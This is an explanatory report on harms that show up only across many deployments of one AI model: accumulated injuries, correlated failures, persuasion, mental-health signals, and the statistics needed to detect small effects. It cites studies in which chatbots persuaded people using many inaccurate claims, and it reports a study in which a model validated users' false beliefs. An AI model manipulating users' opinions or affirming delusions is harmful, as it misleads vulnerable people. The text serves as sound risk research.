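# Risks that emerge only across many deployments of one AI model, and who can assess them

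## What are population-level risks, and why does no one see them whole?

A population-level risk of artificial intelligence (AI) is a risk of harm that an assessor can judge only by looking at all deployments of a model, or of several models, together. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, seldom reaches the public as one product. One company, the model provider, develops it, and thousands of other organisations, the deployers, run applications on it, such as a bank's customer service chat, a homework tutor or a tool that ranks job applicants. Each deployer sees only its own users. It will usually notice a dangerous fault in its own application, but a slow drift in public opinion, or a low injury rate that recurs across thousands of products, may go unnoticed because it shows only in the combined data, which no single organisation holds.

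Suppose 5,000 deployers each run one application on the same model, each application has 10,000 users, and one user in 10,000 is harmed each year, say by following bad advice about a medicine and ending up in hospital. Each deployer can expect one case a year, while there are 5,000 cases a year across all 50 million users. If the cases are independent, about 1,840 deployers will have no case in a given year, about the same number will have exactly one, and about 1,320 will have two or more. A deployer with one case can hardly tell whether the model, its own set-up or bad luck caused it, and a deployer with none has no reason to investigate.

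### How a total can differ from its parts

The hospital cases are an example of accumulation, in which many small effects add up to a large one. Changes of opinion can accumulate too. Suppose the model leans slightly to one side on a political question, enough to change the mind of one user in a thousand. It would then change ten minds at each deployer, too few for the deployer to notice. Across all 5,000 deployers it would change 50,000, which could decide a close election.

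Correlated failure is a different problem, in which many deployments fail at the same time or in the same way because they share a component. It can arise without any change in the average. If the rate stays at one case per deployer per year, but a single fault in the model causes all the cases once a decade, each deployer has nine years with no cases and then ten cases in one year. The total across all 5,000 deployers is zero for nine years and then 50,000. If the cases were independent, the yearly total would stay within about 140 of 5,000 in nineteen years out of twenty, and hospitals and insurers could plan for it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a study of which AI losses insurers will cover, describes an update that makes a model invent facts in reply to a certain kind of prompt, so that every firm that deployed the model has the fault simultaneously. Reinsurers cannot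 easily price this risk because a bad update, unlike a hurricane, has no external trigger and no obvious scale of severity such as wind speed.

In distributed misuse, someone splits a harmful activity over accounts, applications or providers so that no single part looks serious. A fraud ring might use one application to summarise a company's public staff list, another to polish a letter in the style of its finance director, and a third to translate the letter. Each request is ordinary office work, so someone has to link the requests, not just count them, to detect the fraud. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants 30 days of traffic to its most capable models retained for this reason. TomAnthony's forum post, *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, quotes the announcement by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, as saying that retention lets Anthropic detect "patterns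 of misuse that are not visible from a single exchange".

Adding up separate risks therefore works for only some of these harms. An engineer assessing a power grid can diagram its generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that this method works for modern AI, in part because interacting AI systems can produce risks that are hard to predict by studying each one alone.

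### From provider to user

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes a chain of four roles. A provider develops the model. A host, often a cloud company, runs it on its own computers. A deployer builds an application that sends requests to the host, and users work with the application. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI develops its models, hosts them and runs ChatGPT, whereas the French company Mistral developed Mistral Large and Microsoft hosted it for other firms to use.

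Real chains are often longer. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat the AI supply chain as a network that links each supplier to the organisations that depend on it. They searched more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. By their account, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. OpenAI knows that IBM is a customer but may not know who IBM's clients are, or who those clients' users are. Cen and colleagues point out that their map is incomplete, because public documents omit private deals and their search was densest around the large providers.

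Some providers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. If a cloud company runs the downloaded model, that company receives the traffic. If a firm or private person runs it on their own machine, they are the only host, and the provider sees none of the usage. Stein and colleagues expect it to be difficult to collect usage data at scale from such small, scattered hosts.

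Even within a single application, people tend to see only part of the system. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) imagine an employee telling a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis, a model writes a reply to match, and the employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report. This can happen without any component malfunctioning. Neumann and Singh explain that each party typically sees only the components it manages, so typically nobody sees them all. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) describes a similar problem for buyers, who need information about the risks that is at best spread across several places and at worst unavailable. Both works consider a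 single application. Population-level risks are also hard to see because they emerge across applications, and the people involved in one application don't see the others.

### Who sees what

The table gives the usual position of five kinds of observer. Much of it follows from the account by Stein and colleagues. Contracts and legal powers can change individual entries. "Direct access" means that a deployer's software calls the model on the provider's own service.

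| Observer | Prompts | Outputs | Accounts | Real-world outcomes | Other providers' traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its own applications and direct access, for a limited time; often not through a cloud host; never on private machines | As for prompts | Its direct customers, seldom their users | Little beyond complaints and incident reports | None |
| Cloud host | Passes through its machines; privacy terms limit what it may keep or examine | As for prompts | Its customers, seldom their users | Little | Yes, for each provider whose models it hosts |
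| Deployer | Its own application | Its own application | Its own users | Some, for its own users | Only what its own application sends them |
| Regulator | None by default; may request or compel data | As for prompts | None by default | Incident reports, surveys, official statistics | Only what each company reports |
| Outside researcher | Conversations that users donate | Donated conversations, and AI output found online | Hardly any | Surveys and public incident databases | Samples, where donors use several providers |

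The entries for provider and host depend on commercial terms that can change within months. By default, OpenAI keeps logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to monitor abuse by customers with direct access. According to AWS documentation from April 2026, model providers had no access to customers' prompts or the models' replies on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon hosts other companies' models, though AWS reserved the right to share scores from its automatic abuse checks with them. By June, AWS had a setting that passes the prompts and replies to the provider, and it required that setting for access to certain models.

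The column for real-world outcomes contains the least information. In the medicine example, the deployer may have a transcript of the bad advice and a hospital has the patient's record, but nobody has both. Stein and colleagues want governments to link such information, and cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which links its monitoring of a drug across the population to observations by individual doctors. They also think it would be useful to know which firms use which models. If a few AI systems screen job applications for many employers, an applicant whom one system unfairly marks down may be marked down by every employer that uses it, and no single employer's records would show this.

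### Why every safety case can be sound while the total is unacceptable

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators and companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics concluded that complying with design rules did not push companies to assess their systems thoroughly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope, or the conditions under which the case holds. Readers should presume that the system is unsafe until the arguments persuade them otherwise. The UK armed forces' definition, reproduced in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), also includes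 scope: the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

A duty holder is the party legally or formally responsible for showing that a system is safe. In British law on offshore oil and gas, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* define the duty holder for a production platform as its operator. The operator may not start work until the authority has accepted its safety case. Among other things, the case must show that the duty holder's management will ensure compliance with the law in matters "within the duty holder's control". That limit is reasonable, since an operator cannot be responsible for a platform that someone else runs.

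Suppose each of the 5,000 deployers is the duty holder for its own application and writes a safety case for it. Each expects one injury a year among its 10,000 users, describes its warnings and complaints procedure, and satisfies a competent reviewer. All 5,000 cases may be correct, but each covers only one application, so nobody has made a claim about the total number of injuries.

The total harm from a model matters even when the risk to each user stays the same. If harms are independent, there is some force in the objection that only individual risk counts, since the benefits also grow with the number of users. But the Ministry of Defence's guidance requires risks to be not only tolerable but as low as reasonably practicable, which involves weighing the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would prevent. Suppose each user has a one in 10,000 chance of injury a year, and a repair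 to the model costs £10 million. For a deployer with 10,000 users, the repair would prevent one injury a year, and few people would call a refusal to pay unreasonable. Across all deployments, with 50 million users, it would prevent 5,000 injuries a year, at £2,000 each in the first year alone. A precaution can therefore be well worth its cost for the population even though every deployer has correctly calculated that it is out of proportion for its own users. The total matters more directly when failures are correlated, since 50,000 injuries in one week may overwhelm hospitals that could have treated 5,000 spread over a year.

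The choice of objective can also hide the total. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit on acceptable risk of a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Five thousand separate fatal accidents in 5,000 applications would not count as one such event.

Safety law has ways of handling parts that affect each other. The Ministry of Defence expects project teams to reconcile the safety cases of sub-systems with the case for the system that contains them. Offshore duty holders must notify the authority at least 21 days before two installations carry out work together that could materially affect the risk on either. Both rules depend on somebody knowing which parts belong together. The deployers of a homework tutor and a pharmacy chatbot that run on the same model do not know that their products are connected, and no one is in charge of both. *Agentic AI Systems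 and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) centres on a different case, in which many AI agents on one model may together breach an institution's tolerance for risk while each looks acceptable alone. An institution that runs all the agents can at least count them and set the tolerance. For 5,000 unrelated deployers, somebody would first have to decide how much total risk is tolerable.

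The provider also cannot vouch for every use by testing the model. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents in small and medium-sized firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than how a firm had configured it. Vendors evaluate models on precisely specified tasks, so their results reveal very little about how a model will behave for someone who describes the job in a sentence.

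This raises the questions of who can assess the total and whether only the provider can. Deployers know the details of their own applications, while the provider has, for most models, the widest single view of the traffic. If only the provider can assess the total, regulators and the public would have to rely on evidence from the company whose product is being judged. That company's view also leaves out its competitors' models, most of what happens after a conversation ends, and every copy of its model on a private machine.

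## When do small effects per conversation add up to a large harm?

Nobody can count changed minds as a hospital counts admissions, so an assessor has to estimate the total from its factors. For a shift in opinion, the estimate is:

net effect = people reached × exposures per person × effect per exposure × share that persists − effects in the opposite direction

Suppose 200 million adults each discuss politics with an AI model twice before an election. Each conversation raises their chance of voting for one party by a quarter of a percentage point, and a fifth of that effect lasts until polling day. If every conversation favours the same party, the remaining shift is 0.1 percentage points per person, or 200,000 votes. If those 200,000 people split evenly between the parties, the net effect is zero, and if they split 120,000 to 80,000, it is 40,000 votes. In a two-party race, each voter who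 switches also takes a vote from the other party, so the gap between the parties changes by twice these numbers.

The formula gives a second conversation the same weight as the first, which is doubtful because the second cannot persuade anyone the first has already persuaded.

Injuries are simpler to add up. If bad advice about a medicine puts one patient in hospital, good advice to another patient does not undo the injury, and it still counts a month later. The expected total is the number of users times each user's chance of injury.

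In the 1980s, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the related point that many people at a small risk of disease can produce more cases than a few people at a high risk. Suppose that, besides the 50 million users with a one in 10,000 chance of injury a year, another 100,000 take several medicines at once and have a one in 100 chance. This high-risk group would have 1,000 injuries a year, compared with 5,000 among the 50 million. Even if the provider prevented every injury there, five-sixths of the total would remain. The low-risk group has more injuries because it is 500 times larger, while its risk is only 100 times smaller.

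Rose's argument depends on the small risk being real. If harm begins only above some threshold, such as several hours a day with a chatbot, most users face no risk, and it makes more sense to look for the few above it. For opinions, the equivalent question is whether an ordinary conversation changes people's views at all.

### How far one conversation can move someone

In experiments, a conversation moves people much further than a quarter of a point. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 UK adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 models, each instructed to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average stayed for seven exchanges and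 nine minutes. Compared with a control group, their agreement moved by 9.4 points in the average condition, and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points.

Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points in how far they shifted people's opinions. A provider can therefore change the persuasive effect of each conversation across thousands of applications by releasing an update, whether or not it intends to. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

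Researchers disagree about how much the conversation itself contributes to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive or customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If they are right, AI-written posts and leaflets could have much of the same effect, and these reach people who would never use a chatbot.

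The formula needs the share of people who change sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 on an agreement scale still disagrees. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues came closer to measuring this in a study of elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, published in *Nature* in December 2025, in which chatbots argued for one candidate or the other. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 people took part in the US experiment, and that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. It also cites David Rand, a senior author of the study, as saying that roughly one in ten respondents in those two countries, and one in 25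 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In one, 56 competitive debaters, each at least a semi-finalist in a major international competition, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI models did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the models. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

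The models' advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while a model wrote 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had since been coached. In the last experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. A campaign that relies on canvassers can reach only as many people as its staff have time for, and using a model removes most of that limit.

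### Why the effect may not reach the electorate

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part. Nature Asia notes that participants in the study by Lin and colleagues also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real political settings. A campaign has to spend money to find people willing to talk.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares the persuasiveness and cost of chatbots with those of traditional campaigning. In two survey experiments with about 10,400 people, a chatbot was roughly as persuasive as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign advertisement. Both raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then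 spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to the chatbot, which led to 55 conversations. Including the cost of running the model, each conversation cost $3.68, or $74 per vote if 5% of conversations change a vote. Offering people $1 to talk lowered the cost to $53 per vote, and recruiting them on Prolific, a paid research platform, lowered it to $48. The researchers estimated that traditional advertising costs $100 per vote.

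The comparison depends heavily on how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment is assumed to survive in the real world. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate this. The median answer was 14%, but the study used the lowest, 1%, which turns a 5-point effect into 0.05 points. At 14%, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7, far less than one won by a chatbot. The study applied no discount to the chatbot, although it found that people on Prolific were more willing to engage with it than people who came through Meta. It therefore does not establish that chatbots persuade more cheaply than advertisements.

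Its figures on reach are more informative. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement that offered payment, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If the same proportion held for 130 million American adults, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed votes. That averages 0.04 points per person who saw the advertisement, less than half the 0.1 points in the example above. If each conversation had an effect of 5 points, 4 million of 200 million people (2%) would need to have one to reach an average of 0.1 points. At $53 per vote, this would cost about $10.6 million, assuming the price did not rise as willing people ran out.

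Political scientists have long found that campaigns have little persuasive effect. Chen and colleagues cite Kalla and Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, which found minimal persuasive effects from campaign contact in general elections. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) reported 59 randomised experiments on political advertising and found small effects regardless of the context, message, sender or receiver. Rand told Scientific American that the chatbot results challenge the prevailing view that political minds are very hard to change. The two sets of findings may conflict less than this suggests, because people can ignore a leaflet or a phone call, however good its argument, whereas participants in the chatbot studies read long messages and replied to them.

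Advertising that has only a small effect on each person can still win many votes. Chen and colleagues estimate that a month of YouTube advertisements reaching 42 million people would win 21,000 votes, even if the effect were only 0.05 percentage points per person.

The effects also fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. When they contacted their 2026 participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

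A campaigner can time conversations for the last week before a vote, so decay matters little there. It matters a great deal for slow drift through everyday use, which depends on whether repeated conversations build on one another. If 40% of an effect survived each month and people had one such conversation a month, the total would level off at 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. At that rate, an effect of 12.9 points would fall to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. The measured effect was still 1.9 points, so the loss seems to be fast at first and much slower later. Ten conversations that each left 1.9 points would move someone by 19 points if the remaining effects added up, but by only 1.9 if each conversation just renewed the effect of the last. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question of whether the effects add up for future research.

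### When opposing effects cancel

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots for Trump moved Harris voters towards him and chatbots for Harris moved Trump voters towards her. If both campaigns used the same technology and reached similar numbers of people, their effects on the result would mostly cancel out.

A political lean in the model itself would not cancel out in this way. A model that slightly favours one side when asked about politics may do so both in a homework tutor and in a bank's customer service chat, with no rival campaign using the same model to reach those users. Other providers' models could offset this lean or share it. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that companies that build persuasive models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even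 if both sides had equal access.

A voter who hears inaccurate claims from both sides may vote as before but come away believing false claims from each. In the 2025 experiments, the models persuaded mainly by supplying many checkable claims. Under the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Among the 2026 participants, the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied.

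A biased model may have less influence on people who suspect the bias. In the experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view of academic economists over three rounds, and it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. But a bias that changes the views of only one user in a thousand may be too small for any user to notice, so suspicion may not protect them from it.

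The experiments provide the least evidence about everyday conversations, the case that matters most for a general-purpose model. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so providers don't need to buy an audience. But most of those conversations aren't attempts to persuade anyone, and the effect of each one is largely unknown. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies that found that ordinary exchanges with chatbots can shift political views. The 9.4 points from the 2025 experiments came from a model instructed to persuade, so an assessor who applied that figure to everyday conversations would probably overestimate the total effect by a wide margin.

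### Rates from real use

Providers can also count signs of trouble in their users' conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of a mental health crisis. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these estimates into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic.

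Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace their moral judgement with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. In a severe case of the first kind, the model might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. The researchers classed the distortion as actualised when the conversation showed, for instance, that the user had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the model wrote. To show the scale, they assumed a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. The table applies that assumption to their rates.

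| What the provider's classifiers looked for | Source | Rate | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 people a week |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | OpenAI | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million people a week |
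| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 conversations a day |
| Actualised distortion of the user's view of reality | Sharma and colleagues | 0.048% of conversations | 48,000 conversations a day |
| Actualised distortion of the user's actions | Sharma and colleagues | 0.018% of conversations | 18,000 conversations a day |

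A deployer with 10,000 weekly users and the same rates as ChatGPT would expect about seven of them to show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. It would need a procedure for handling these cases, but would have far too few of them to learn much.

OpenAI's counts do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. As OpenAI notes, mental distress exists in every society, so any product with 800 million users will have many users in crisis. People in distress may also be more likely to turn to a chatbot. To show that the chatbot caused any of the distress, a researcher would need to know how common distress is among similar people who don't use one. The same person can appear in more than one category and in more than one week, so adding the three rows together or multiplying them by 52 could count some people more than once.

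The classifiers also make mistakes, which matter more when the condition is rare. Suppose a test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the condition. Among a million people, the test would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flag 9,999 who don't. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

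The 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent are best treated as the first factor in the formula, the number of people reached, in a group for whom a bad reply could be fatal. OpenAI's rates are consistent with the replies making matters worse for one in 1,000 of them, or 1,200 people a week, and also with the replies helping the same number by persuading them to seek help. The company estimates that changes to its models cut the rate of replies that fell short of its own standards in such conversations by 65%, which is evidence about the replies but not about what happened to the people.

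The study by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to showing harm, but it doesn't establish cause either. The model most often validated what the user already believed, and the most common pattern was users actively seeking that validation and building on it. Some of them might have held the same beliefs just as firmly without a chatbot. But the actualised rates are probably too low, as the researchers say, because someone who acts on bad guidance and regrets it may never return to say so.

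The daily counts should be treated with caution for other reasons too. They refer to conversations, not people, and one person may have many. They also apply Claude's rates to a hypothetical chatbot with at least ten times the sample's traffic, whose users may want different things. The classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but it could still rate a moderate case as severe, which would matter because severe cases are so rare.

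Rose's argument may not apply here. Software development accounted for about 40% of the conversations, but fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Software therefore contributed fewer than four such conversations per 1,000 overall, and relationships and lifestyle would contribute about four if they made up only 5% of the traffic. If so, a provider could address much of the problem by focusing on a small part of its traffic, at least for this kind of harm.

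Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A deployer that judged its chatbot by user ratings could therefore count the conversations that most concerned Sharma and colleagues as successes. Among conversations that users submitted as feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. Newer models may have behaved differently, the mix of people who sent feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more.

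## How can an effect too small for one application to detect be measured?

Counts such as OpenAI's can't show harm without a comparison group. The most reliable way to get one is to randomly assign people to use a model or not, or to use different versions of it. Even then, the groups will differ a little by chance, so a small effect is hard to distinguish from chance unless the groups are very large.

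### How many people a test needs

Suppose an experimenter gives a chatbot to one group, withholds it from another, and compares their average scores on a loneliness questionnaire. People's scores vary for many reasons unrelated to chatbots. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average, and the variance is its square. Group averages vary less than individual scores because high and low scores offset each other. With n people in each group, the measured difference is typically off from the true effect by √(2 × variance / n), called the standard error.

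By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In practice this means a difference of about two standard errors. If the true effect were exactly that size, the measured difference would fall short about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That chance is the power of the test. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of people needed in each group:

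n = 16 × variance / effect²

Lehr (1992) recommended in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* that statisticians memorise this formula for rough estimates. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. For 90% power, the 16 becomes 21.

For an effect of 0.01 standard deviations, the formula gives 16 / 0.01², or 160,000 people per group. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Detecting a change from 50% to 50.1%, or one person in a thousand, therefore takes 16 × 0.25 / 0.001², or 4 million people per group. Solving the formula for the effect size gives the smallest effect that a test with a given number of people will usually detect.

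| People per group | Smallest effect, in standard deviations | Smallest change in a 50% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.3 points |
| 5,000 | 0.057 | 2.8 points |
| 160,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 points |
| 4 million | 0.002 | 0.1 points |
| 25 million | 0.0008 | 0.04 points |

An experimenter can detect the same effect with fewer people by measuring everyone before the test as well as after it. If the earlier score has a correlation of 0.9 with the later one, it accounts for about four-fifths of the later score's variance, and the number of people needed per group falls from 160,000 to about 30,000. This works for stable traits such as party loyalty but hardly at all for rare events. If a new model doubled the rate of medicine injuries from one to two in 10,000, a test would need about 240,000 people per group to detect the change, and knowing who was injured last year would barely reduce that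 number.

### What thousands of inconclusive tests add up to

If one of the 5,000 deployers in the earlier example withholds the model from half of its 10,000 users and then asks all of them a political question on which opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is one percentage point. If the model changes the mind of one user in a thousand, the effect is a tenth of a standard error, and the deployer has a 5.1% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% if the model had no effect.

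If all 5,000 deployers run this test and the model is harmless, about 4,750 of them will find nothing. If the model is changing one mind in a thousand, about 4,744 will find nothing. A regulator would therefore be wrong to take thousands of these null results as proof of safety. A null result from one deployer does show that the effect there is probably no more than about two percentage points.

The deployers that found a significant effect would also mislead the regulator. Of about 256 significant results, nearly 100 would point in the wrong direction. All 256 would overstate the size of the effect about twentyfold or more, because a measured difference must be nearly two points to be significant in a test of this size.

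Pooling the measurements, and not just each test's verdict, would work much better. With 25 million people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.014 points, so an effect of 0.1 points would be easy to detect. But someone would have to arrange, before the tests began, for all the deployers to ask the same question, keep a random group without the model, and share their results whether or not they found an effect. Pooling also wouldn't remove a flaw that all the tests shared. If people who lost the chatbot tended to leave the application and stop answering surveys, combining 5,000 tests would give a very precise but wrong estimate.

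### What advertisers and Facebook found

Advertisers faced this problem long before chatbot providers did. An advertisement costs so little to show that it can be profitable even if it changes very few people's behaviour. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 online experiments, which cost $2.8 million in total and were mostly run with large US retailers. The two economists did much of the work at Yahoo, which could randomly choose who saw an advertisement and link those people to the advertiser's sales records.

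In Lewis and Rao's typical campaign, the advertiser spent 14 cents per customer and needed to raise sales by 35 cents per customer to earn a 25% return. Sales over the two weeks averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75, so by the formula above, each group needs about 735,000 people. Lewis and Rao calculated that an advertiser with 200,000 people in total would fail to detect any effect of this highly profitable campaign 74% of the time. Half of the real campaigns reached more than a million people, yet only 10 of the 25 experiments could reliably show whether the advertising had any effect, and only three could distinguish a 50% return from a return of zero.

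Advertisers also can't solve the problem by comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an advertisement breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the advertiser had aimed it at people who were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than everyone else, that existing difference would be 600 times the advertisement's effect. The same weakness affects comparisons between people who choose to use a chatbot and people who don't.

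Facebook ran a much larger experiment on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, described in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012). About 60 million adult users saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who had already voted. About 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw no message, with a standard error of 0.17. The message without pictures had no measurable effect.

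Even with 61 million people, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, mainly because only 1% of users were in the control group. If Facebook had divided the matched users equally, the standard error would have been about 0.04 points. Bond and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found online appeals ineffective because their samples were too small to detect effects of this size.

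They also measured spillover, the message's effect on the friends of people who saw it. For each close friend who saw the message, a user was 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote. The researchers estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through friends. Comparing users who saw the message with users who didn't would miss most of this effect, because nearly all the friends of the control group had seen it too.

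In both cases the platform could decide what each user saw, had millions of users, and could obtain a record of what they did off the platform. A model provider has the first two advantages but seldom the third. Even US voting records show only whether someone voted, but not for whom.

### Comparing versions of a model

The easiest experiment for a provider is to give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users. The provider can do this with millions of people at little cost, while a deployer can do it only with its own users. Because everyone uses some version of the model, the experiment measures the difference between versions and can't detect a harm that all the versions cause. The groups also affect each other, since people who have the old version still read posts and emails that others wrote with the new one.

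*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports the largest such trial with detailed measures of wellbeing that a provider has helped to run. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or free conversation, which made nine groups of about 109 people. For a given amount of daily use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, but these advantages disappeared with longer use.

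People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But the researchers didn't assign how much time people spent with it. Although they adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, someone whose month went badly may have used the chatbot more as a result. Loneliness and socialising also both fell slightly over the trial. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute either change to ChatGPT, because everyone in the trial used it and a holiday or the season could have been the cause.

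Outside researchers can run similar trials on models with published weights. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B by adjusting its internal calculations, so that some acted like a friend and others were distant. They assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

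The friendlier versions increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their sense that the AI understood them by 10. Four weeks of use produced no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. A simple comparison of two groups this size would usually detect an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations, so a benefit or harm of 0.01 would have gone unnoticed. The design also didn't stop people in either group, including the one with a single conversation, from using AI outside the trial for companionship or emotional support. A third of the main group had done so in the previous year, most of them through general-purpose chatbots.

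Kirk and colleagues also found that people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A provider that chose between versions after a day or two would therefore overestimate how much people will like the friendlier one in the long run.

### Staggered releases

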